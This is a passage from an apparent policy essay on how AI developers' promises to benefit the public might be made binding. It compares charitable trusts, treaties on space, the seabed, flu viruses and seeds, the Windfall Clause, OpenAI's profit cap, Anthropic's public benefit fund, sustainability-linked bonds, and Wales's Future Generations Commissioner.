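In 1918 Milton Hershey gave his shares in the chocolate company to a trust for the Pennsylvania school he had founded. The trustees, who still control about 80% of the votes, replaced most of Hershey's board in 2007 after poor results. In 2016 the food company Mondelez abandoned a $23 billion takeover attempt, largely because the trust would not sell.

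The trustees were worse at supervising themselves. They chose their own successors, and some stayed for more than a decade on six-figure pay. In 2006 the trust spent about $12 million on a struggling local golf course, far more than appraisers thought it was worth. Pennsylvania's attorney general investigated and in 2016 secured limits on the trustees' pay and terms, and several long-serving trustees left. The same office had blocked the sale of Hershey in 2002, so its supervision has been both useful and expensive. The LTBT also chooses its own members, but no official has the job of supervising it.

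Patagonia's owners avoided most of the conflict by removing the investors. In 2022 the Chouinard family gave all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust, and the other 98% to the nonprofit Holdfast Collective, which receives whatever profit the company does not reinvest. The trust, which the family guides, approves the company's directors and any change to its charter. Nobody with a right to vote loses money when Patagonia puts its environmental aims first. But the structure is only four years old and the founding family is still in charge, so it is little evidence of how trustees behave without a founding family.

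When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the ice cream maker's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories. Several American states withdrew almost $1 billion in pension money from Unilever, and a critic named Fried complained to Fortune that the independent directors "could do whatever they wanted". The board had authority over the mission, but Unilever owned the assets, and in 2022 it sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling the ice cream in the territories.

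### Two readings of the LTBT

On the favorable reading, the LTBT is a real check. Its trustees can replace more than half the board of one of the world's most valuable companies, and no investor can stop them, however many shares it buys. If directors they chose delay a product for safety reasons, Delaware's protection for PBC directors makes the decision hard to challenge in court. The trustees may also have influence that outsiders never see, because a chief executive who knows that they choose most of his board has good reason to settle disagreements before a vote.

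Mowshowitz is more skeptical. He thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and that the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds and their slowness in filling Kreps's seat support his view. The trustees are also not publicly known to have blocked anything that management wanted. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a better record, having formally requested delays. It can also act directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to work through directors who may disagree with them.

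Each reading probably fits a different period. While the founders remain and the staff trust them, the trustees would probably lose an open fight over a release, although they could make it slow, public and embarrassing. Once Class F lapses, the trustees will be the strongest force in the company, and an outside investor or a hired chief executive would find them hard to ignore. Most of the founders are in their thirties and forties, so Class F may not lapse for decades, but Dario Amodei expects the most dangerous decisions about AI to come within a few years.

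## Treaty promises and the contracts that carry them out

The people whom AI developers promise to benefit live in nearly 200 countries, most of them far from a Delaware trust or a California attorney general. Governments have made promises on that scale to one another since the 1960s. The broadest resemble AI developers' missions and have given poor countries almost nothing they can demand. Two narrower agreements, one on flu viruses and one on seeds, put the promise into contracts that companies sign, and one of them has raised a substantial amount of money.

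### Space and the benefit of all countries

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) requires countries to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". More than 110 countries, including all those that have launched astronauts, have joined the treaty and are legally bound by this duty. Article VI applies the duty to companies indirectly, by making each country responsible for its private operators and requiring it to authorize and supervise them. The United States is therefore responsible for what SpaceX does in orbit.

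The Outer Space Treaty doesn't define the benefit that Article I promises to all countries, or set up a body to judge whether a country has provided it. International courts generally can't hear a case unless both countries have accepted their authority, and no country has sued another over Article I. Developing countries spent years asking for firmer duties, but the declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996 left each country free to decide every aspect of its cooperation. In 2015 the US Congress gave American companies the right to own whatever they mine on the Moon or an asteroid. Some governments objected that this was hard to reconcile with the treaty, but their objections didn't change the law.

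Other countries have still gained a lot from space. Anyone with a phone can use GPS for free, and countries without satellites get weather data from those that have them. But the United States chose to provide GPS and could restrict it, so no other country has a right to it. Similarly, a developer that offers the world a free chatbot provides a real benefit that it can withdraw at any time.

### An institution for the seabed

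In 1967, Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the deep ocean floor should belong to everybody. Potato-sized lumps rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the bed of the Pacific, and he feared that the few countries able to reach them would take them all. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) adopted the idea in Article 136, which declares the seabed beyond national limits and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind".

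The convention gives mankind as a whole all rights to the minerals and, unlike the space treaty, sets up an organization to act on its behalf. That organization, the International Seabed Authority, is based in Jamaica and has about 170 members. A company that wants to explore or mine needs a contract with the Authority and a sponsoring member country. The Authority can fine a contractor for serious breaches or cancel its contract, and a special chamber of an international tribunal in Hamburg hears the disputes.

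The rules for sharing the benefits are patchier. A company from a rich country that wants to explore for these nodules usually has to propose an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority reserves half of it for developing countries. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds exploration rights over some of these reserved areas through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. Both countries expect to earn something from the arrangement, but the rule was probably not meant to give a Canadian company rights to areas reserved for developing countries.

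Contractors must also train scientists from developing countries, and some have done so for years. The convention requires the Authority to share mining income equitably, but its members have never agreed on a formula.

Article 82, by contrast, sets precise payments for oil, gas and minerals that a country extracts from its own continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. The country pays nothing for the first five years of production, 1% of the value of production in the sixth year, and one percentage point more each year until the rate reaches 7%. For a field producing $1 billion a year, the country would owe $10 million in year six and $70 million a year from year twelve. The Authority would then distribute the money. No payment has come due yet.

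The Authority has also not shared any income from mining, since no company has yet mined the deep seabed commercially. Even if one did, the sums might be modest. If a mine sold $1 billion of metal a year and paid a 5% royalty, the Authority would receive $50 million, which is about $300,000 for each member country, or less than a cent for each person on Earth.

The Authority has been drafting its rules for commercial mining for about a decade. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish them, but the deadline passed without any rules. In July 2026 the Authority's council delayed the rules again and extended a disputed exploration deal, as reported in Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. Many members are in no hurry to finish, and some forty countries want a pause or a ban until scientists understand the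 damage from mining. These countries can claim to be protecting the common heritage just as plausibly as the countries that want to mine it.

### Mining under American law

The United States never joined the convention. Its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license companies to mine in international waters. The act originally came with a small tax meant to pay into a fund for sharing seabed income with other countries, but the tax lapsed after ten years, before anyone had mined anything.

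The Metals Company applied in 2025 for an exploration license and a mining permit under this act. NOAA has since certified the exploration application, and the company expects a final decision on both by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). A second firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., cleared an early regulatory stage in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026) criticizes the American route as a way around the UN's protections.

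Two conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September, alleging that the agency published none of the documents the public needed in order to comment, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a statement by one of the plaintiffs, the Center for Biological Diversity. An American court would be very unlikely to hear a claim for mankind's share of the nodules. Like California's attorney general in his suit against OpenAI, the groups used a narrower law that a judge could apply.

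A company with only an American permit would owe the Authority nothing. But the convention forbids its members to recognize rights to minerals mined outside the system, which could make the metal hard to refine or sell in Europe or Japan. The Authority could also cancel the contracts of a company that holds rights under both systems. Nobody knows how firmly its members would act, and several of them want the metal.

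### Flu viruses in exchange for vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) started with more bargaining power, because its members had physical possession of virus samples that vaccine makers wanted. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and it expected Indonesians to be the last to get it.

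Countries adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011 after four years of negotiation. They agreed to keep sharing flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and companies that want the viruses sign a standard contract with WHO. A vaccine maker must choose at least two of six commitments. The options include giving WHO 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic, selling WHO 10% at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The others concern antiviral drugs and free licenses. WHO and the company can negotiate vaccine percentages between 5% and 20%.

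WHO gets its vaccine shares as the doses leave the factory. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, it depended on donations, and most arrived after the worst was over.

WHO has signed more than 100 of these contracts, which secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. The contracts also cover up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. If the world's factories made 4 billion vaccine doses in the first year of a pandemic, 11% would be 440 million, enough for 220 million people at two doses each. That is far short of what poor countries would need, but their health workers could get the vaccine at about the same time as health workers elsewhere.

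Companies that use WHO's flu laboratories also pay a yearly contribution. WHO set the total at $28 million for the whole industry, about half of what the laboratory network cost to run. WHO has collected $350 million and has used the framework to support 86 countries, mostly by helping them detect and prepare for outbreaks. The obligation to pay comes from the framework, a resolution of WHO's members that does not legally bind companies, but they have paid most of the money.

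The vaccine commitments bind the companies, and WHO doesn't have to prove standing because it is a party to the contracts. The commitments have never been used, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. The framework covers only influenza, so Covid-19 did not trigger them.

The contracts might also fall short in a serious pandemic, because they bind manufacturers but not the governments of the countries where the factories are. In 2021 India held back most exports of Covid vaccine from the Serum Institute, the main supplier to the international program for poorer countries. A flu vaccine maker could be willing to hand over its 10% and still be unable to get the doses out of the country.

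### A percentage of seed sales

Plant breeders need old crop varieties and wild relatives of crops, which may carry resistance to a disease that has not spread yet. Under the 2001 Plant Treaty, which now has 155 members, governments pool seed collections of 64 food crops and forage plants. The pool has about 2.6 million samples, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Report to the Governing Body on the Implementation and Operations* (2025). A breeder who wants a sample must accept a standard contract, which sets out when a payment is due.

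Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025) describes the two ways a company can pay. Suppose a company sells $100 million of wheat seed a year, and $10 million of that comes from a new variety it bred with a sample from the pool. If it restricts other breeders from using the variety, usually with a patent, it owes 0.77% of the variety's sales, or $77,000 a year. If it leaves the variety open for research and breeding, any payment is voluntary. Or it can pay 0.5% on all its wheat sales, whether or not they contain anything from the pool. It then wouldn't have to trace each variety's ancestry, but it would owe $500,000 a year.

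A Colombian seed bank that sends beans to a Dutch breeder has little reason to check, fifteen years later, whether the breeder has paid. The small farmers who would gain from the money are not parties to the contract and will probably never hear of it. The contract therefore names a third-party beneficiary, an outsider with the right to enforce it, and the treaty's members gave that role to FAO. FAO can ask either party for information about whether that party has met its obligations. If FAO suspects a breach, it can open a dispute without showing that it has lost anything itself. The dispute goes from negotiation to mediation and then to binding arbitration.

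This arrangement neatly solves the problem that made Ann Cracherode's gift to the Bishop of Durham fail. The beneficiaries are scattered across dozens of countries, but FAO can complain on their behalf. California's benefit corporations could give an outsider a similar role in their articles, but they don't have to, whereas every breeder who takes a sample must accept FAO in that role.

By August 2025 the treaty's database contained 116,763 signed contracts. Any payments under them go to a Benefit-sharing Fund for farmers and researchers in developing countries. FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025) lists everything the fund had received by 16 May 2025.

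| Who paid | Total since the fund began | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, voluntarily | $33.1 million | 90% |
| A UN fund for agricultural development | $1.5 million | 4.1% |
| Seed industry associations, voluntarily | $1.4 million | 3.8% |
| Users of the pool, under the contract | $0.8 million | 2.2% |

The contracts have raised an average of about $7 each. Only six users have ever paid. Nunhems, a Dutch vegetable seed company, paid $732,301, another Dutch company paid $88,135, and the other four paid a total of $4,244. Norway's government has given fourteen times as much as all six combined.

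The fund does useful work with the governments' money. Its fourth round paid for 19 projects in 27 developing countries, and by FAO's latest report on the fund, those projects had produced 708 new crop varieties for local farmers. But the members did not intend the fund to depend on Norway's generosity when they wrote percentages into a contract.

### How users avoid paying

Much of the shortfall involves no cheating, because many recipients never sell anything. CGIAR, a network of public crop research centers, found that only 11% of the seed requested from its banks was for breeding, and about half was for research. A new variety can also take a decade or more to reach the market, and the contracts only came into use in 2007.

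The treaty's negotiators deliberately let companies avoid payment by keeping their varieties open to other breeders, because they saw shared varieties as a benefit in themselves. In most countries, the ordinary legal protection for a new variety lets other breeders use it, so a company can own a variety and still owe nothing. The treaty's members were supposed to consider, within five years of its start in 2004, whether to make payment compulsory in these cases too. They have repeatedly put off the decision, according to FAO's *Report on Possible Measures to Encourage Natural and Legal Persons* (2022).

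Other companies avoid using the pool's seeds in their most profitable crops, typically corn and soy, to keep their payments down, according to participants at a December 2024 meeting in Frascati, Italy. The facilitators' summary, FAO's *Informal meeting on the Enhancement of the Functioning of the Multilateral System* (2025), also includes a survey of sixteen large seed companies, which together had signed fewer than 1,500 contracts in eighteen years. Unimproved seed and material from seed banks made up only about 5–10% of what these companies used, because they mostly breed from modern varieties.

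A breeder can also order from the American government's seed bank. *The Use of the SMTA by the USDA* (Meienberg and Kloppenburg, 2025) found that the bank requires the contract for seeds it ships abroad but, for deliveries to American addresses, only if the bank itself acquired the seeds under the contract, whoever orders them. In 2024 about 85% of the bank's roughly 180,000 samples stayed in the country, and American and foreign companies took 54% of its sorghum. Both researchers work for groups that campaign for seed sharing, but they rely largely on the bank's own documents. The US government told the Senate before ratification that the treaty covered only international transfers.

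Finally, a company may not need a physical sample of the seed, which is what the payment terms apply to. Breeders increasingly look up a plant's genetic sequence in a database and edit the useful gene into a variety they already own. The seed companies at Frascati pointed out that they still need physical material to breed from, so sequence data is not yet a complete substitute.

FAO's powers do little against these methods, since none of them necessarily breaks the contract. FAO is not publicly known to have taken a company to arbitration. Members have also been reluctant to let it collect much more information. When they met in Lima in November 2025, Morocco proposed that the treaty's staff gather the information seed banks must already report about their contracts and share it confidentially with the governing body. Canada objected and the proposal was dropped.

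The Lima meeting was supposed to approve a new system after twelve years of talks. One option was a subscription, under which a company would pay a small share of all its seed sales and wouldn't have to trace anything. Proposed rates had come down to between 0.01% and 0.1%, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Enhancement of the multilateral system of the ITPGRFA*. If companies worldwide sold $70 billion of seed a year and all of them subscribed, even the lowest rate would bring in $7 million a year, more than eight times what users have paid in total since the fund began.

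The members failed to agree. On the last evening, the chair offered a compromise that left the payment rates for the next meeting, but many developing countries refused to adopt a complicated contract they had only just received, in English only. Many of them also wanted companies to pay for using genetic sequences, and many rich countries didn't want that in the contract. Because the treaty's rules require consensus, companies can go on using the existing terms for as long as a few governments on either side hold out.

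### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

WHO's members have been trying to extend the flu bargain to other diseases. On 20 May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which would bind the countries that ratify it. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produce them, at least half of that as a donation. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, which has to supply the details.

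WHO member states originally meant to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) by May 2026, but on 1 May they agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases would take part, and whom an advisory group would report to. Delegates told Ramakrishnan that the mood was calm and that they saw no reason to rush. After another two weeks of talks in November, member states restated their aim of having the annex ready for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

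Much of the disagreement is again about genetic sequences. Richer countries want drug companies to have open access to them, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026), a Geneva publication on the talks. Many developing countries want companies to accept obligations first. The case for open access is serious, because a delay of even a week at the start of an outbreak could lead to a great many deaths. In January 2020 the American company Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's sequence, without needing a sample. If using the sequence had required a signed contract, most companies would presumably have signed, but a dispute over the terms could have held up the vaccine. However, if companies can use sequences without accepting any obligations, developing countries give up the bargaining power that Indonesia had in 2007.

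### Something companies can't get elsewhere

WHO has collected more than 400 times as much from flu companies as the Plant Treaty has from breeders, even though the flu companies' yearly contribution is not legally binding. The breeders signed binding contracts to pay a percentage, and FAO can enforce them.

The most likely explanation is how much companies would lose by staying out. A flu vaccine maker that fell out with WHO's laboratories would struggle to keep its products up to date. But a big seed company has its own collections, and it can get much of what else it needs from the American seed bank without conditions. Seabed mining fits this pattern too. Most of the world recognised the Authority's legal monopoly over the nodules, but companies began to leave its system when the United States offered them its own permit.

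The comparison is imperfect because the two systems have different users and payment terms. WHO deals with a few dozen large companies, while the Plant Treaty deals with thousands of breeders, universities and hobbyists. Flu payments are due every year, whereas a seed payment is due only if a product succeeds and its developer restricts access to it. The Plant Treaty might have raised far more by charging a flat yearly fee for the same seeds.

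The standard contract was still useful in both cases. It turned a promise between governments into a debt that a particular company owes, and it let seed banks complete more than 100,000 transfers without negotiating each one. A named enforcer can help keep a company from cheating after it signs. But to get the company to sign at all, it is important to control something the company needs, and an enforcer can't make up for lacking that control.

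AI developers made most of their promises without having to bargain with anyone who could withhold something they needed. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were an exception because OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring, but they could use that leverage only once. WHO can bargain with flu vaccine makers repeatedly, because the viruses keep changing and the companies have to keep returning to its laboratories.

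## Formulas that fix how much is owed

WHO's flu contracts and the Plant Treaty both state part of what a company owes as a percentage. A number lets an outsider work out what is due and compare it with what the company paid. It also lets the parties agree on a penalty in advance, so nobody has to persuade a judge that a breach caused harm.

US tax law sets a minimum yearly payout for private foundations, which are charities that usually get their money from one family or company. The minimum is about 5% of the value of a foundation's investments, so one with $1 billion owes $50 million. The tax authorities can check this without judging whether the foundation has been generous enough. If it pays only $30 million and doesn't make up the difference by the end of the next year, it owes a tax of 30% on the missing $20 million, or $6 million. If it still doesn't pay, the tax rises to 100%.

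AI developers have attached several numbers to their promises, but mostly without the penalty.

### The Windfall Clause

The most detailed formula for AI came from researchers at Oxford, with some funding from OpenAI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that developers sign a contract with a distributor, an organization that would spend money for humanity's benefit. Developers would give the distributor part of their profits if those profits reached a scale no company has ever reached.

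The payment depends on the developer's pre-tax profit as a share of world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Like income tax, it has brackets, and each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. The rate is zero on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above 10%. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a profit of 2% of world output would be about $2.4 trillion.

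| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Profit in the slice | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 2% | $1,200 billion | 20% | $240 billion |
| Total | $2,400 billion | | $250.8 billion |

The company would give away a little over 10% of its profit, or about $31 for every person on Earth. Earning more would never leave it worse off, because it keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar in the 20% bracket. The 1% bracket is partly meant to let companies practice with small payments before large ones fall due. In 2020 only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach it. Alphabet made roughly $160 billion before tax in 2025, so it would now be in the 1% bracket and owe about $400 million.

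The obvious way to avoid paying is to keep reported profit low, for example by booking earnings in a sister company that never signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would extend the clause to all affiliates and use consolidated accounts, which combine the whole group's results. But those accounts would not stop a company from spending its earnings on itself. If the company in the example put $1.3 trillion into training its next models, its profit would fall to $1.1 trillion and its payment to $9.8 billion, but it would still have the better models. The report's best answer is to base the payment on the company's stock market value, which is hard to push down without upsetting shareholders. The company might then owe money in a year with no profit, though it could pay in shares.

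High rates could also discourage useful investment. Suppose a project returns 20% a year before tax, or 15% after a 25% corporate tax. In the top bracket, the clause would take half of the pre-tax return, leaving 5% if the payment were not tax-deductible. Few companies would take much risk for that. The objection is weaker at the 20% rate, which would leave 11%. The top bracket may also never apply, because a company with a 20% profit margin would need half of all the revenue in the world to reach it.

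The contract looks easier to enforce than most mission statements, because the distributor is a party to it and could sue. But the company and the distributor could agree to weaken it, and the public would have no say. A company earning 2% of world output might also be able to persuade a government to release it from the contract.

It is less clear that directors would sign. Delaware lets companies make reasonable gifts, and its courts treat the 10% limit on tax-deductible corporate donations as a guide to what is reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing is easy to justify because windfall profits are so unlikely that the promise costs almost nothing. This argument gets weaker as AI companies grow. Investors who value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion expect very large profits, so its board would now give up something valuable by signing. The clause is cheapest to sign before anyone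 knows which developers will earn windfall profits, but no leading developer is publicly known to have signed one.

A clause might also make developers less reckless, because a company that must share its windfall has less to gain by rushing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explores this with a mathematical model of companies racing to build transformative AI. In the model, companies benefit from agreeing to a clause under a wide range of conditions, and they agree more often when the race is more dangerous. These results are encouraging, but real companies may behave differently.

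### OpenAI's cap on returns

When OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and any further return would go to the nonprofit. The cap was part of the investors' legal terms, so it was much more binding than the Charter, but it was so high that it would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history.

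By 2025 that was a realistic prospect, and investors wanted the cap removed. SoftBank, which was leading a $40 billion funding round, could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Altman argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. The October 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit 26% of them.

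Whether the nonprofit gained from the exchange depends on how well OpenAI does. If the caps on all investors had totaled $1 trillion and OpenAI ended up with $1.2 trillion to share out, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the caps, compared with $312 billion from a 26% stake. With the same caps and $5 trillion to share out, it would have received $4 trillion, compared with $1.3 trillion from the stake. The caps were therefore worth most to the public if OpenAI built AGI and made enormous profits from it, the outcome its mission is about. The nonprofit also received a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years, but OpenAI did not say how many when it announced the deal.

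The attorneys general reviewed the exchange, but the public had no vote. The cap was easy to check and legally binding, but it was removed when it was about to become expensive.

### What the OpenAI Foundation spends

The stake does give the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, money to spend much sooner. Not For Private Gain values the stake at close to $200 billion. In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.5% of that value. A private foundation of the same size would have to pay out about $10 billion. If it paid out $1 billion and did not make up the shortfall in time, the first penalty would be $2.7 billion.

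The OpenAI Foundation is a different type of charity, so the 5% rule does not apply to it, and the restructuring agreements set no minimum either. In October 2025 it announced a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience, with no deadline. At $1 billion a year, meeting that commitment would take 25 years.

Outsiders would struggle to check even the $1 billion. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 American nonprofits. Its home page has since carried news about public health data, AI forecasts for small farmers and voice technology, but no total for grants paid.

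A new foundation has good reasons to start slowly. The Gates Foundation spends about $9 billion a year, but it has more than 2,000 employees and decades of experience. OpenAI's shares are also hard to sell while the company is private, and they might be worth far more in ten years. But a slow start is hard to reconcile with the company's own forecasts. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, so the people who lose jobs to it may need help soon.

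Making the nonprofit a private foundation would be a clumsy way to require a minimum payout. A private foundation and its insiders together generally cannot hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock, so the nonprofit might have to sell shares that help protect its control of OpenAI. The attorneys general could have required a minimum payout without imposing the other private foundation rules. A 2% rate would come to about $4 billion a year.

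### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published a month before the company's stock market listing, commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted.

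*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the fund has received 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. The baseline is reportedly the listing price of $83, so the first increase could come at $124.50. After that, "every 50% increase" could mean that each step adds half of the original price or that each is 50% above the last. The table shows both readings, assuming that each 2% is about 339 million shares, that the board approves every increase and that the fund spends nothing.

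| Fund's stake | Share price, adding $41.50 each time | Fund's value | Share price, rising 50% each time | Fund's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $83.00 | $70 billion | $83.00 | $70 billion |
| 7% | $124.50 | $148 billion | $124.50 | $148 billion |
| 9% | $166.00 | $253 billion | $186.75 | $285 billion |
| 11% | $207.50 | $387 billion | $280.13 | $522 billion |

At $170 a share, the fund gets 9% of the company under the first reading and 7% under the second, a difference of about $58 billion. Anthropic has said it will publish the valuation milestones, and these should show which reading is correct.

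The board's discretion could make an even larger difference. If the directors never added any shares, the fund would be worth $176 billion at $207.50, less than half the figure in the table. They would also face an awkward choice at each trigger. Just below $124.50, the fund's 5% is worth about $105 billion, and a cent later the directors could add $42 billion of stock at the other shareholders' expense. O'Keefe and colleagues warned against such sudden jumps because they give a company a reason to avoid reaching the threshold. Anthropic's directors would not need to avoid it, because they can decline to add the shares.

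The fund and other pledges by Anthropic, its founders and its employees together cover roughly 20% of the company's shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The founders' promise to give away 80% of their own stakes was worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The pledges vary greatly in how binding they are.

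| Pledge | Amount | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| First 5% for the fund | 846.8 million shares | The fund has the shares, but Anthropic owns the fund |
| Each further 2% | About 339 million shares | No, the board decides |
| Spending by the fund | No amount or date | No |
| Matching employees' donations | One or three shares for each share pledged | Probably, because formal plan documents set the ratios |
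| Founders' 80% | $112 billion at the listing price | No, the prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable" |

Anthropic chose a wholly owned company over a charity for the fund so that it could switch between forms of giving. That is a reasonable aim if the best use of the money turns out to be cash payments to millions of people, which charity law makes harder. But no attorney general supervises the fund as a charity, it has to disclose less than a foundation would, and it is not subject to the 5% payout rule, which would require it to spend about $3.7 billion a year. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, warned that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Until Anthropic publishes the fund's rules, outsiders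 cannot tell whether a later board could take the shares back.

### Bonds with a penalty built in

Companies have more experience with automatic penalties for missing environmental targets. A company that sells a sustainability-linked bond agrees to pay its lenders more interest if it misses a stated goal. Enel, a large Italian power company, sold the first in 2019. Some of its later bonds set a goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions from power generation to 148 grams per kilowatt-hour by the end of 2023, but Enel only got down to 160 grams.

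Enel had a decent excuse for missing its emissions target. Russia had cut gas supplies to Europe in 2022, and the Italian government wanted coal plants to generate more power. If Enel had only promised to do its best on emissions, a court might have accepted that excuse. But the bonds made no exception for it, so the interest rate rose by a quarter of a percentage point on roughly €11 billion of debt. Bondholders received about €27 million more a year without having to sue.

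The payment was about 0.4% of Enel's ordinary profit for 2023, so it probably had little effect on how the company ran its power stations. The money also went to bondholders, although most people harmed by the emissions are not investors in Enel. A formula for an AI developer would need to name a recipient who represents the public, as the Windfall Clause does with its distributor.

Other companies chose terms that made them unlikely to pay. In 2022 Bloomberg News examined more than 100 of these bonds, worth almost €70 billion, and found that most had climate targets that were weak, irrelevant or already met. In a World Bank paper that year, the economists Imtiaz Ul Haq and Djeneba Doumbia described further loopholes. A company can set the target date close to the bond's repayment date, so that the higher rate applies only briefly, or keep the right to repay early. On a €1 billion bond, a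 quarter-point penalty that applies only in the final year costs €2.5 million.

An early study by Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon found that many issuers saved more from the lower interest rate investors accepted at the start than they could lose in penalties, so they were better off making the promise even if they broke it. An AI developer that writes its own formula could likewise choose a target it expects to meet anyway.

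### Goodhart's law

Even an ambitious number can stop measuring what it was meant to measure. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

In the 2000s the British government told English hospitals to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the clock started only when they came in. Waiting times still fell a great deal, so the target was useful.

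An AI developer required to give away a fixed sum could count spending that helps its own business toward the total. It might donate credits for its chatbot and value them at full price, although they cost much less to provide. Not For Private Gain has raised a related concern about RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed from their businesses, whereas OpenAI's contribution came from its Foundation. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's contribution saved the company money and added nothing for workers, but would still count toward a payout target.

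Some of the most important benefits are almost impossible to count. Suppose a developer delays a model for two months because it might help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can count how many attacks the delay prevented, even though the company can calculate the revenue it lost. A formula that rewarded measurable benefits, such as the number of people using free AI tutors, would make the delay look like a failure.

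A formula could instead use a measure of effort, such as the share of a company's computing power that goes to safety research. But the company would still decide what to call safety research, and much of the work that makes a chatbot safer, such as training it to follow instructions reliably, also makes it easier to sell.

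## Representatives for people who cannot act for themselves

When a company decides for itself what counts as safety research, its decisions are easier to challenge if someone outside the company has the job of challenging them. Courts already appoint representatives for individuals. A judge can appoint a guardian for a small child, for example, who then hires lawyers and signs papers in the child's name. Governments and charities have extended the idea to groups that can't organize, such as people not yet born and patients in poor countries, and New Zealand has extended it to a river.

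A representative's usefulness depends on her powers. Suppose an AI developer promises to involve a representative of the public before it releases a model. If it only has to consult her, it can hear her objections and release the model anyway. If she can also see the test results, she may discover that the model is dangerous and warn an official or the press, unless a confidentiality agreement stops her. A veto would let her block the release herself, while a right to sue would let her ask a judge to block it, but only if the developer had broken a promise or a law. Both powers would be of little use without access to documents such as the test results, because she would have to guess when to use them.

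### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires Welsh public bodies, from ministers and local councils to the National Library, to publish objectives that contribute to seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales. They must take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. They must also take account of the long term, so a council that wants to save money by closing youth clubs is supposed to consider whether the closures will lead to more crime and ill health ten years later.

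The Act also created a commissioner, appointed by the Welsh ministers, to act as "guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs". The commissioner can advise any public body and formally review how well it is protecting long-term interests. A body under review must hand over relevant information. It must then take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, unless it has a good reason not to or decides on a different course, in which case it must publish an explanation. The commissioner has no veto and no special right to go to court.

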